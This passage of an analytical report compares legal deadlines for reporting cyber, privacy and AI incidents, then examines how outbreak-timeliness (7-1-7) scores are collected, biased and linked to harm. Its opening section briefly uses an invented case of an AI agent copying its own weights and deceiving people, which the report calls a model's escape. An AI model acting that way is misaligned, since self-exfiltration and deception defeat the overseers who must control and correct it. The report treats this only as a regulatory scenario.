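| SB 53 | 21 September: the safety team identifies a critical safety incident | 6 October (15 days) |

The due dates are up to 17 days apart, though the company knew the main facts on 16 September. It would report to the privacy regulator first and could report last to California's Office of Emergency Services, the closest of the four to a crisis authority. SB 53's 24-hour limit would apply only if someone were in imminent danger.

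Small changes to the case would change which reports are due and when. If the board committee had met on 16 September, the SEC filing would have been due on 22 September, nine days earlier. If a privacy regulator decided that the company should have been aware from the first alert, the GDPR report would have been due on 17 September, and a report sent on 19 September would be two days late. If the agent had copied its weights without deceiving anyone or causing injury, SB 53 would probably not require a report.

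If the same incident happened in January 2027, a New York deadline would also apply. In this calendar, it would fall on 19 September if the time limit ran from the investigators' findings, or on 24 September if it ran from the safety team's conclusion. A company can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong starting point by recording when it received the first alert, when it confirmed each fact and when it made each legal judgment.

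### Late reports and unnecessary ones

A regulator can calculate the share of notifications that are late only if it knows when each company became aware of its incident, and the company normally supplies that date. Twitter's report would have looked on time by the company's own dates. An official share of late notifications will therefore tend to be too low unless regulators investigate.

Measuring from discovery avoids the legal argument, but it doesn't show whether companies met their legal deadline. The security firm Redscan obtained British records for the year before the GDPR took effect and found that companies took 21 days on average to report a breach after discovering it. Most of them were not yet required to report within 72 hours, so the figure shows how far practice had to change rather than how many companies broke the law.

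The law firm Paul Hastings studied the first year of filings under the SEC rule and found that companies made 78% of their disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident. So most companies that filed did not use the flexible trigger to delay for long. But the study covered only companies that filed, and the rule's main weakness is that companies need not file if they never decide an incident is material.

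Regulators sometimes fine companies for reporting a breach late, separately from the security failure. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days after the deadline. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into revealing login details and stolen the data of more than 4,000 customers. The company learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 but did not report it until 7 February. The fine was small for a company of that size.

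In 2024, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for its delay in reporting a cyberattack. An intruder had put malicious code on one of its network devices. SEC rules for stock exchanges required immediate notice, but the company spent four days deciding that the impact was negligible. The SEC argued that the regulator needs to hear about an attack before the company has finished assessing it, because the same attack may be hitting others.

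Penalties for failing to report also encourage companies to report too much. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's privacy regulator said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, and about a third concerned incidents that turned out not to need reporting. Under the SEC rule, some companies disclosed cyberattacks as material before deciding whether the attacks were material. In May 2024 the SEC's head of corporation finance asked companies to disclose such attacks in a different part of the form, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

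Over-reporting makes more work for the regulator, whose staff have to read every report, including the ones they discard. It is still safer than under-reporting when a harmless-looking incident could be part of a larger attack, because staff can't examine an incident that nobody reported. European privacy regulators nevertheless supported both the higher risk threshold, which would reduce the number of reports, and the longer deadline in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

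There is some evidence that disclosure reduces harm. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states before and after they adopted breach disclosure laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. Because the study looked at the effect of telling customers at all, it doesn't show whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 96-hour one, or whether telling a regulator helps.

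Public deadlines also give attackers another way to threaten their victims. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's break-in within four days, although the rule requiring this had not yet taken effect.

### The burden on responders

In the first three days of an incident, the people who know most about it are usually trying to contain it, and every report takes some of their time. Companies often have to send several. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A panel held by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard in 2026 that an incident at a single utility can still require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions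 (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*).

The EU has the same problem because companies there report cyber incidents under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Commission proposed a single EU website where a company could report once, and the site would forward the report to every authority that needs it. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expected this to help only a little, since it would not cover some duties and several regulators could still bring cases over the same facts.

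Six member states, including Germany and France, thought a single website was the wrong remedy because it would leave the differing rules in place, according to comments circulated in the Council of the EU. Their objection is sound. In the invented AI case, a shared website would have saved the company some data entry but left the due dates just as far apart.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states have since chosen national reporting portals instead of the EU one. Their June draft would also require the Commission to compare the deadlines, thresholds and definitions in five laws within six months of the new law entering into force. The AI Act isn't one of the five, so AI developers could end up with a separate set of deadlines even if the EU aligns the others.

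Regulators reply that they have already limited the burden. Under most of these laws, the first report can be short and incomplete. In NIS2's 24-hour warning, a company mainly states whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. Under the directive, governments should not let reporting divert people from handling the incident. The European privacy regulators have drafted a common form for breaches. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA around existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

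The reply is more convincing for first reports than for later ones. In November 2026 CISA introduced a reporting form with more detailed questions about how attackers behaved. Mascellino reports that the agency wants better data so that it can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. That is a good reason to ask, but finding the answers takes work, and many companies that commented on CIRCIA wanted less work and a narrower scope. Asking for a few facts in the first day and the technical detail after containment would serve both the agency and companies better than extending every deadline.

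### What happens after the report

When a reporting deadline is counted from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can detect the incident very late and still report on time. BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for more than a year on average, but under such a rule, the victims' time to report would have started only when they found out. The share of companies that report on time therefore doesn't measure how quickly companies detect incidents.

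A report can also arrive on time without the authority doing anything about it, but two of the EU laws set a time for the recipient to respond. Under NIS2, the national response team or other authority should reply within 24 hours of an early warning where possible, with advice on containment if the company asks for it. Under Article 73, the national authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. These could include ordering a dangerous system off the market, but the authority could also decide that a much weaker measure is appropriate.

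SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but doesn't say how quickly. A developer could legally report a model's escape on the fifteenth day, and the report could then wait to be read. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without naming companies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish the dates an outsider would need to measure that wait or the decision latency after it.

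## Collecting the dates and calculating the results

Officials usually have to piece together an outbreak's dates from clinic registers, laboratory forms and investigation reports, and then decide how to handle any that are missing. As a result, two teams could publish quite different 7-1-7 scores for the same outbreaks.

The usual baseline for those scores comes from Bochner and colleagues, who reviewed 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health systems detected 22 of the events (54%) within 7 days, notified authorities of 29 (71%) within 1 day and completed the early response to 20 (49%) within 7 days. Only 11 events (27%) met all three limits.

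### Choosing the events

Governments chose the 41 events because they were serious, represented the risks the countries faced and had usable records, so the sample wasn't random. This made sense because they wanted the results for planning. But well-organised responses probably leave better records, so the sample may make the five countries' performance look better than it was.

A country can avoid this problem by scoring every event, but it still has to decide what counts as an event. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events over 18 months in Thailand, 950 of them single cases. South Sudan received 414,057 alerts in the two years after it adopted 7-1-7 and classed nine as outbreaks, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Thailand has about six times as many people as South Sudan but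 counted about 160 times as many events, so the two countries' scores measure very different things.

Officials should write down the rule for including events before they look at the dates, and list any events they leave out. Liberia, for example, counts one confirmed case of mpox or three of measles as an outbreak. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, found 138 events there between January 2024 and June 2025 and scored 134. They left out the other four mainly because laboratories had no reagents and had to send samples abroad. Those four had probably missed the response limit because confirmation was delayed. Counting them as failures lowers Liberia's score only from 43% to 42%, but a country that always left out such outbreaks would hide its worst laboratory delays.

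### Finding the dates

In Thailand, regional staff searched for the dates in the national event database, field reports, investigation reports and laboratory results. If a date was missing, they phoned the local team. They then typed much of the same information into two systems. Some staff were unsure whether detection meant the day a patient fell ill or the day the patient went to hospital. The detection date is the date of the first record, which could well be the day of the hospital visit.

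Some diseases don't fit the definitions well. Thai officials date the detection of extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis to the first diagnosis of tuberculosis. A laboratory then needs 3 to 12 weeks to identify the drug resistance, and clinics report the case only after that, so the report misses the 1-day limit for notification. The Thai researchers suggest starting the notification interval at the laboratory result. This would give clinics a fairer score, but the weeks in the laboratory would no longer count towards any interval. Officials could make the change and time the laboratory work separately.

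Each date should have its source beside it, because the date in a computer system may differ from the date of the event in the field. Thailand's malaria programme, for example, has its own time limits, including 7 days for a response, and its database closes each week on a Tuesday. *Evaluating Thailand's malaria reactive surveillance and response strategies for malaria elimination* reports that, according to staff, the system could mark a response as late if a case appeared on Monday and the team responded on Wednesday. A reviewer with the team's own log could correct this.

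A second person should also check the dates, because officials who score their own work may favour dates that make them look good. Eight consultants checked every event in the Thai study, although they normally check about a quarter of events. Bochner and colleagues planned to test whether different assessors would choose the same dates for an event, but they hadn't done so when they published their results.

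### When dates are missing

If a response date was missing, Bochner and colleagues used the latest date they had. Suppose a team's last recorded action came 5 days after notification, but nobody recorded when the laboratory confirmed the cause. The outbreak would meet the response limit with a time of 5 days, even if confirmation took 20 days. This method can only make responses look faster, so the true share that met the limit may be below 49%.

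The Thai study instead left out events with missing dates. Staff could calculate the detection interval for 1,299 events and the notification interval for 1,241, but the response interval for only 860. They had all three for 827 events, of which 410 passed. That is the published score of 50%, but nobody knows how many of the other 608 events passed. If P events passed, M have missing dates and N is the total, the true share lies between

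P/N and (P + M)/N

For Thailand, that is between 410/1,435, or 29%, and 1,018/1,435, or 71%.

Cambodia's range is even wider. Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, had full timing data for only 58 of 134 events. They acknowledge that better-organised responses may have left more complete records, which would make the country's score too high.

| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, 2024–25 | Liberia, 2024–25 | Cambodia, 2023–25 |
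|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | 41 chosen | 1,435 | 138 | 134 |
| Events with all three intervals | 41, with any gaps in response dates filled | 827 | 134 | 58 |
| Met detection limit | 54% | 85% | 72% | 62% |
| Met notification limit | 71% | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Met response limit | 49% | 83% | 59% | 86% |
| Met all three | 27% | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| Possible range for all three | Unknown | 29–71% | 42–45% | 21–78% |

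The ranges run from the result if every step with a missing date was late to the result if every one was on time. Officials with access to the records can narrow them. For instance, an event with a late notification has already failed the 7-1-7 target, even if nobody recorded the response.

Officials can also adjust for the type of disease. Thai staff had full dates for 90% of events involving dangerous or emerging diseases, and 63% of those passed. They had full dates for only 53% of respiratory infections, and 45% of those passed. The 827 events therefore include a disproportionate share of dangerous or emerging diseases, which scored better. Applying each disease group's pass rate to all the events in that group lowers Thailand's score to about 48%. This assumes that events with missing dates went as well as similar events with full dates, which may be too generous. Of the 39 events in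 Thai hotels, only 7 had full dates, and 1 of those passed.

Percentages are easy to misread without the number of events behind them. In the South Sudanese study, four of the nine outbreaks with full dates met the target, but the summary gives this as 44% for 18 outbreaks, which suggests that eight did. Record-keeping improved after the country adopted 7-1-7, from full dates for two of 25 outbreaks to full dates for seven of nine. The share of these that met the target went from one of two (50%) to three of seven (43%), which is too few outbreaks to show a decline.

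Large datasets need the same care. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks, but about 85% of them were in Thailand, so an overall average would mostly reflect that country's results. The Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* combines data from more than 30 countries that chose to share it. These countries may well be faster than the rest, or at least better at keeping records.

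### Medians, shares and chance

The median times for the 41 events were 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for the response. Only 27% of the events met all three limits, even though each median was close to its limit, because many events that met one limit missed another.

If meeting one limit had no bearing on meeting the others, the expected share would be

0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49 = 0.19

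or 19%. The actual 27% is higher, so the same events tended to do well at more than one stage. Part of the reason is that some kinds of disease are easier at every stage. Repeating the calculation within each of the study's six disease groups gives about 9 expected passes, compared with 8 without the grouping and 11 in reality. Chance could explain the rest.

In the later studies, the expected and actual shares almost match: 52% and 50% in Thailand, 42% and 43% in Liberia, and 47% and 48% in Cambodia. If the stages are independent, a country would need to meet each limit about 97% of the time for 90% of its events to meet all three.

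A score based on 41 events is also imprecise. One standard formula for a 95% interval, which shows the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share that passed, n is the number of events and z is 1.96. For 11 passes out of 41, the interval runs from about 16% to 42%. A country that scored 27% one year and 40% the next on this many events could not rule out luck.

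The formula assumes a random sample, so the real uncertainty about the five countries is greater. Bochner and colleagues say the way they chose events rules out any further statistical inference. For Thailand, the same formula gives a narrow interval of 46% to 53%, but that interval doesn't account for the missing dates, which matter much more there.

Small countries may have to wait years for a clear trend. Jetoh and colleagues estimate that Liberia needs two or three more years of data to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 or 2 days.

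### Comparing types of event

The mix of diseases can also shift a country's score from one period to the next. Liberia's pass rate rose from 36% in the second half of 2024 to 50% in the first half of 2025. Of the 60 events in the later period, 50 were mpox, which causes visible skin lesions and which Liberia generally handled faster than other diseases. In Cambodia, all 12 outbreaks of foodborne illness passed, and without them its score drops from 48% to 35%.

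Results for vaccine-preventable diseases were poor in the five-country study, and they are also worse than for other diseases in a larger dataset. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) compares 109 outbreaks of these diseases with 484 other outbreaks. Health authorities completed the early response in time for 39% of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks and 60% of the others. They met all three limits in 23% of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks and 40% of the others. No polio outbreak met the full target, partly because laboratories need several steps to identify the strain. The Alliance also blames poor coordination, since routine vaccination programmes often manage these outbreaks outside the emergency system.

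The vaccine-preventable outbreaks came from 12 countries and the others from 20, so differences between countries could explain part of the gap. Liberia's results suggest the gap is real, because officials there met the response limit for 32% of vaccine-preventable outbreaks but 65% of mpox outbreaks.

The Thai study's discussion describes responses to vaccine-preventable diseases as notably slower, but in its own figures 86% of them met the limit, compared with 83% for other events. Only half of the vaccine-preventable events had the dates needed for this calculation, so the true percentage could be much lower. A country that breaks its results down by disease should therefore give the number of events beside each percentage.

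### Same word, different interval

Results from different studies can look comparable when they aren't. For example, in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026) analysed 83 outbreaks that African governments reported for 2024, but they used time limits from African surveillance guidance, which differ from those in 7-1-7.

| | Bochner and colleagues | Moussana and colleagues |
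|---|---|---|
| Detection ends when | Someone first records the event | The first patient reaches a health facility |
| Detection limit | 7 days | Less than 3 days |
| Share that met it | 54% | 40% |
| Notification limit | 1 day | 1 day |
| Share that met it | 71% | 73% |
| Response ends when | The last early response action is done | The response begins |
| Response limit | 7 days | 2 days |
| Share that met it | 49% | 59% |

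The median time to detection in the 2024 data was 4 days, and about three-quarters of the outbreaks were detected within 7 days. Detection therefore may not have got worse, even though comparing only the percentages would suggest that it had and that the response had improved. These figures don't prove that detection improved either, because a patient can reach a clinic days before anyone there records a suspicion.

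The response times are even less comparable. Moussana and colleagues found a median of 1 day to begin a response. The matching figure in the five-country study is the median of 0 days to the first action, not the 8 days to complete all the actions.

Moussana and colleagues also lacked the dates when districts heard about outbreaks, so they used the dates when national authorities heard. If the national authorities heard later than the districts, this makes notification look slower and the response look faster. They think this had little effect on their conclusions about notification, since most outbreaks met the 1-day limit anyway.

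Studies that use the 7-1-7 limits can define the dates differently. In Cambodia, the notification date is the day the national response team tells the health ministry that an event is confirmed. The response interval therefore excludes any work done while officials wait for confirmation, which may help explain why Mom and colleagues found a median response time of only 1 day.

### Outbreaks nobody has found yet

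None of these scores can include an outbreak that is still undetected. A Congolese score calculated at the end of April 2026 would have left out the Bundibugyo epidemic, which had probably begun in February. The outbreaks that take longest to detect enter the data last, so recent scores tend to be too good.

Suppose six outbreaks begin on 1 June, and officials detect them after 2, 4, 6, 20, 60 and 150 days. On 30 June the officials know of four, with a median detection time of 5 days, and 75% have met the 7-day limit. By the end of the year they know of all six. The median is now 13 days and only 50% have met the limit, although the dates for the first four have not changed.

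This could affect Liberia's figures. The longest detection time fell from 69 days in the first half of 2024 to 30 days in the first half of 2025, which Jetoh and colleagues found encouraging. But their data covered events only up to the end of June 2025, so an outbreak that began in May and was detected in August would be missing.

Periods can be compared fairly only if outbreaks in each have had the same amount of time to be detected. Officials could group outbreaks by the date they emerged, wait until six months have passed for every outbreak in the group, and count only those detected within six months of emerging. This leaves out outbreaks that take longer to detect. A country that improves its surveillance may also start finding outbreaks that began long ago, which would lengthen its detection times, so it should publish the number of outbreaks it finds as well as the times.

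A response that is still under way causes a similar problem, which statisticians call censoring, because its final length is unknown. If a laboratory result is still outstanding 10 days after notification, the response has already missed the 7-day target, and officials should record the failure immediately instead of treating the date as missing. If the result is outstanding after 3 days, they should wait before judging the response. To calculate medians, they can use a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research that accounts for unfinished intervals.

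### The commonest causes of delay

Most of the studies also counted bottlenecks. The table shows the most common bottleneck at each stage and its share of all bottlenecks officials recorded for that stage.

| | Detection | Notification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | Health workers didn't suspect the disease (29%) | The people who found the event didn't report it (22%) | Lack of money or other resources (16%) |
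| Thailand | Patients sought care late (38%) | Poor coordination between health units (31%) | Health workers lacked training (15%) |
| Liberia | Low community knowledge or trust (15%) | Lack of money or other resources (39%) | Logistics and shipment delays (33%) |
| Cambodia | Patients sought care late (28%) | No surveillance contact in the clinic, or late reporting (29%) | Low community knowledge or trust (16%) |

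Detection often depends on patients and the first health workers they see. In Cambodia, many patients went to private clinics, where staff were less likely to recognise or report an outbreak. Response delays in Liberia often had practical causes, such as broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel. An analysis listed with the 7-1-7 Alliance's *2026 Epidemics That Didn't Happen* report found that a shortage of resources was the most common bottleneck in the response across countries, affecting 30% of outbreaks.

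Some of these causes would not appear in an assessment of a country's capacity. Bochner and colleagues tried to match 291 bottlenecks and enablers to indicators in the Joint External Evaluation, and 40 had no match. These included conflict, poor mobile coverage and a lack of public trust.

A list of bottlenecks doesn't show which ones caused an event to miss its target. In Liberia, officials recorded 331 bottlenecks at stages that met their limit and 211 at stages that missed it. Only one type, low community knowledge, was significantly more common when a stage missed its limit. It made up 22% of the bottlenecks in late detections and 9% in timely ones. Jetoh and colleagues compared many types, so this difference could be due to chance.

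Fixing a suspected cause and measuring the interval again is more informative. After Nigeria set up a fund that gave outbreak investigators quick access to money, the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2.

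## Checking whether faster detection and response reduce harm

After Nigeria set up its fund for outbreak investigators, the median time to respond fell by four days. That doesn't show that fewer people fell ill. It also doesn't show that 7-1-7 caused the drop, since a country can set up a fund without measuring anything. We need separate evidence for whether speed reduces harm and whether adopting the target makes a health system faster.

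### Eighty-four outbreaks in Uganda

*Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025), a study in BMJ Global Health, provides the most direct evidence on harm. It reviewed 84 outbreaks in Uganda between 2017 and 2022 to see whether those with slower detection, notification or response had more cases, caused more deaths and lasted longer.

Slow detection was strongly associated with all three outcomes. The other results did not support the target. Slow notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, and the time to the first response was not significantly associated with any outcome.

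Holding back a report is unlikely to save lives. The researchers' explanation is that large, severe outbreaks alarm people, who then report them faster. Some invented figures show how this can reverse a result:

| | Reported within a day | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 16 outbreaks, 80 cases on average | 4 outbreaks, 100 cases on average |
| Mild disease | 4 outbreaks, 10 cases on average | 16 outbreaks, 20 cases on average |
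| Both together | 20 outbreaks, 66 cases on average | 20 outbreaks, 36 cases on average |

For each disease, promptly reported outbreaks tend to be smaller. In the combined figures they tend to be much larger because most of them are severe, which is an example of confounding.

Confounding could also hide a benefit from responding quickly, if officials send teams first to the outbreaks that look worst. The study measured the time to the first response, whereas 7-1-7 measures the time to the last of the seven early actions. With only 84 outbreaks, a moderate benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

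The same caution applies to the detection result. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* (Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues, 2025) covers 81 Ugandan outbreaks from 2018 to 2022. Viral haemorrhagic fevers took longer to detect than other diseases. On any given day, health workers were less than half as likely to detect an outbreak of one of these fevers as an outbreak of another disease. These fevers also kill a large share of their patients. In a mixed group of outbreaks, slow detection could therefore be associated with more deaths even if detection speed had no effect on deaths.

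The way outbreaks are recorded and measured may also exaggerate the link. Investigators probably search harder for the first patient in a big outbreak, and finding an earlier one lengthens the detection interval. An outbreak that infects three people and dies out will rarely appear in the data unless somebody notices it quickly, so the records contain few outbreaks that were both small and slow to detect. If an outbreak's duration is counted from the first case, it includes the detection interval, so some association between the two is inevitable.

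Even so, detection delays probably do cause harm. Until somebody detects an outbreak, nobody isolates patients or traces their contacts. Detection can also take far longer than notification. In Liberia, detection took up to 69 days, while notification never took more than 6 days.

The study's results support only the first of the three limits, so Resolve to Save Lives goes too far in concluding that the study reinforces the value of 7-1-7. Resolve to Save Lives and the 7-1-7 Alliance, which wrote the study with Ugandan partners, had an interest in the outcome, though they published two results that don't help their case.

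### Comparing similar outbreaks

Comparing outbreaks of one disease in similar places can reduce confounding. *Timing of outbreak-triggered unit-wide screening and COVID-19 outbreak size in long-term care* does this for 707 outbreaks in care facilities in Okinawa, Japan, between April and September 2022. It compares the final number of infections with the time staff took to test everyone in the affected unit after recognising the outbreak.

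| Delay before testing the whole unit | Outbreak size relative to same-day testing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% smaller | 28% smaller to 26% larger |
| 2 days | 16% larger | 13% smaller to 54% larger |
| 3 days or more | 44% larger | 9% to 91% larger |

These figures adjust for the type of facility, the month, residents' vaccination and whether the first case was a member of staff. They suggest that response time matters, at least once the delay reaches three days. But a short-staffed home may both test late and control infection badly, and these adjustments wouldn't remove the effect of short staffing.

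*The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) compares four outbreaks of Ebola and Marburg, a related virus. The delay runs from the first known patient's symptoms to the declaration, except in West Africa, where it runs from that patient's death to the report to WHO.

| Outbreak | Delay | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, Marburg, 2024 | 19 days | 66 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ebola, 2025 | 25 days | 64 |
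| Uganda, Sudan virus, 2022 | 43 days | 164 |
| West Africa, Ebola, 2013–2016 | 85 days | 28,616 |

Longer delays broadly go with larger outbreaks, but delay alone can't explain the size of the West African epidemic. It went unrecognised for 42 days longer than the Ugandan outbreak. Even if cases doubled every 16 days, the fast end of the range for that epidemic, they would have grown only about 6-fold in that time, yet the West African epidemic was 174 times as large as the Ugandan outbreak. Most of the difference must have come from something else, such as how the virus spread and what people did once they recognised the outbreak. Ugwu and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, since four outbreaks are too few to establish a relationship.

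### Six weeks undetected in Uganda

Uganda declared its 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a form of Ebola, on 20 September. Kabami, Ario and colleagues report that it was the country's seventh Ebola outbreak since 2000 (*Ebola disease outbreak caused by the Sudan virus in Uganda, 2022*), so the health ministry had plenty of experience with the disease.

Lamorde (2023) scored the outbreak against 7-1-7 in a webinar presentation. The outbreak emerged on 5 August, and detection and notification both came on 17 September. Responders completed the early actions on 26 September. Detection therefore took 43 days, notification 0 days and response 9 days. The presentation gives 46 days for detection, but that is the time to the declaration. Ugwu and colleagues date the first symptoms to 8 August, which would make detection 40 days. On any of these figures, Uganda missed the detection limit by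 more than a month and the response limit by 2 days.

At least 43 patients had sought care before anyone recognised the outbreak, and 26 of them had gone first to private clinics. Lamorde lists several bottlenecks, including that private clinic staff didn't know the official descriptions of suspected cases. Community surveillance, weakened by COVID-19, had also missed an unusual cluster of deaths. Funding delays slowed the response.

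The outbreak eventually had 164 cases and 77 deaths. The 43 early patients were about a quarter of the cases. Detection within a week would probably have spared many of them and some of the people infected later, but one outbreak isn't enough to tell how many. The case also shows that a very late start need not lead to disaster, since the last patient's symptoms began on 27 November, about ten weeks after the declaration.

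Ugwu and colleagues cite modelling in which a response five months late produces many times as many cases, approaching the scale of the West African epidemic. Bisanzio, Bosa and colleagues (2024) began modelling the outbreak after the first case report, and the final numbers of cases and deaths fell within their projected range. But a model can fit the outbreak that happened and still be wrong about a five-month delay, because people would probably have noticed the deaths and changed their behaviour in that time.

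### What the models assume

Researchers can use models to compare a fast and a slow response to the same outbreak, which they can't do with real outbreaks. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases* (Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues, 2026) does this for four diseases. The researchers, at the Burnet Institute in Melbourne, simulated outbreaks among 50,000 people and used data from 203 real outbreaks in poorer countries to make the simulations realistic. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and compared starting emergency vaccination at the usual time with starting it on day 15, when a country that only just met the 7-1-7 target would finish its early response.

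| Disease | Usual start of vaccination | Reduction in cases with a start on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera | Day 105 | About 80% |
| Meningococcal meningitis | Day 75 | About 35% |
| Measles | Day 120 | 0–55%, depending on routine vaccination |
| Yellow fever | Day 105 | 0–35%, depending on routine vaccination and local conditions for mosquitoes |

The 7-1-7 Alliance uses these estimates to argue that speed matters. The estimates support faster vaccination, but they don't test 7-1-7. For three of the diseases, the model assumes that somebody detects the first case on day 1. For meningitis, it assumes detection within a day of the fifth severe case in a week. Nearly all the delay is therefore time spent waiting for vaccine, and the results don't measure the separate value of detecting an outbreak sooner.

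A country can also meet 7-1-7 without vaccinating anyone by day 15, because the target requires appropriate countermeasures to start and vaccination is only one of the options. For example, a district that promptly handed out clean water during a cholera outbreak might meet the target and still wait three months for vaccine.

Most of the benefit in the cholera model comes from ending very long delays. Starting vaccination on day 45 instead of day 105 prevents about 55% of cases, and starting on day 30 prevents about 70%. Going from day 30 to day 15 is still worthwhile because it cuts the remaining cases by a third, from 30% of the original number to 20%. But a country that vaccinated on day 45 would prevent more than half its cases and could still fail 7-1-7. Delport and colleagues therefore favour graded targets, which would give a country credit for such progress.

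For measles, the benefit of a vaccination campaign depends on how many children are already vaccinated. With routine coverage of 50%, starting on day 15 prevents about 55% of cases. With coverage of 90%, it prevents about 8%, because the outbreaks are small anyway. Even where coverage is low, starting before day 60 adds almost no benefit. The share of children a campaign reaches matters more than how soon it begins, so a campaign that starts early but misses remote villages could do worse than a later, more thorough one.

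That makes some success stories hard to interpret. The Alliance describes a 2024 measles outbreak in Liberia's Saclepea Mah district that met the target and ended with 113 cases and no deaths. The vaccination campaign raised local coverage from 74% to 97%, and the district had only one case between January and October 2025. The higher coverage could explain the low number of cases in 2025 whether or not the response was fast.

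*Evaluating the 7-1-7 Outbreak Response Metric* (2026) is a modelling study of Ebola, measles and anthrax in central and eastern Uganda. Members of the 7-1-7 Alliance carried it out with support from Wellcome, a British research charity. The harm caused by a day's delay depends on the disease. Ebola and measles pass from person to person, so cases can double repeatedly, though immunity slows measles. People usually catch anthrax from infected animals or their meat. A late warning lets more people eat from the same carcass, but they don't start new chains of infection. A model that treated all three diseases alike would therefore exaggerate the benefit of speed for anthrax.

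### Does adopting 7-1-7 make countries faster?

Uganda adopted 7-1-7 in 2021. From October of that year, its rapid response teams collected the dates for each event and presented them at meetings of the National Task Force, the main body for coordinating outbreak response. According to *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* (2025), the teams had presented 42 events by December 2022. Of these, 52% met the detection limit, 74% met the notification limit, 45% met the response limit, and 24% met all three.

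Those results are almost the same as the earlier ones for five countries including Uganda, where 27% of events met all three limits. They show no sign of a quick improvement, though the mix of events may have differed. The Sudan virus outbreak came about a year after the task force began using 7-1-7, and in 2026 Uganda detected imported Bundibugyo virus within 6 days. Both events came after adoption, so comparing them can't show what adoption achieved.

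Fieldhouse and colleagues have data on Ugandan outbreaks that involved animals or the environment as well as people, from before and after the country adopted the target. Outbreaks ended much sooner in 2019, two years before adoption, than in 2018, and there was no clear further gain after adoption. The time to detection didn't change significantly. Responses were slower in 2022 than in 2018. On any given day, an outbreak still waiting for a response was 71% less likely to get one in 2022. COVID-19 may have slowed responses by taking up staff, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of 7-1-7.

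Detection was also getting faster elsewhere before the target existed. Jetoh and colleagues cite a global study of outbreaks in which the average time to detection fell from 40 days to 19 between 1996 and 2009. Africa's median time also fell between 2017 and 2019. A country that adopted 7-1-7 during such a trend would probably have improved without it.

Liberia's results since adoption are inconclusive. The share of events that met the full target fell and then rose over three half-years, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most local officials thought the training and coordination teams had helped. The researchers asked officials for their opinions in 15 districts that used 7-1-7 and 15 that didn't, but didn't compare the two groups' response times.

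The 7-1-7 Alliance summarised five studies, from Liberia, Cambodia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia, and concluded that "countries that study their own outbreak response get better at it". Wellcome funded the studies and the Alliance supported them. The studies help identify what causes delays, but the summary doesn't compare the places studied with similar ones that hadn't adopted the target, so it can't support that conclusion.

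Stories about individual districts are even weaker evidence. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Widespread adoption of 7-1-7 in Uganda leads to rapid improvement* describes how Kiboga district applied the target to a measles outbreak and later dealt promptly with Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. Fieldhouse and colleagues found that laboratories confirmed haemorrhagic fevers faster than other diseases after detection, so the second outbreak may have been easier to handle quickly. An improvement like this could also be luck. If every district has a 50% chance of meeting the target each time, about half of those that miss it will meet it in their next outbreak without having changed anything.

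The evidence from Nigeria's investigation fund is more persuasive than these stories, because lack of money is a known cause of delay and responses became much faster after the fund was introduced. But this is still a before-and-after comparison, and it is evidence for the fund itself, whereas the argument for 7-1-7 is that measurement leads officials to find and make such fixes. To test that argument, researchers would have to compare how many fixes countries make with the target to how many they would have made without it.

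### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could randomise the order in which districts adopt 7-1-7, a design known as a stepped-wedge trial. Districts still waiting would serve as the comparison group, so researchers wouldn't have to tell any district to detect outbreaks late, which would be unethical. Every district would eventually get the programme. Many countries already introduce 7-1-7 gradually. In Zambia, about half the districts had coordination teams and only 20% had tried the target. South Sudan had reached four of its ten states when it ran out of money to expand. Choosing the next districts by lottery would cost little and would be at least as fair as the usual methods.

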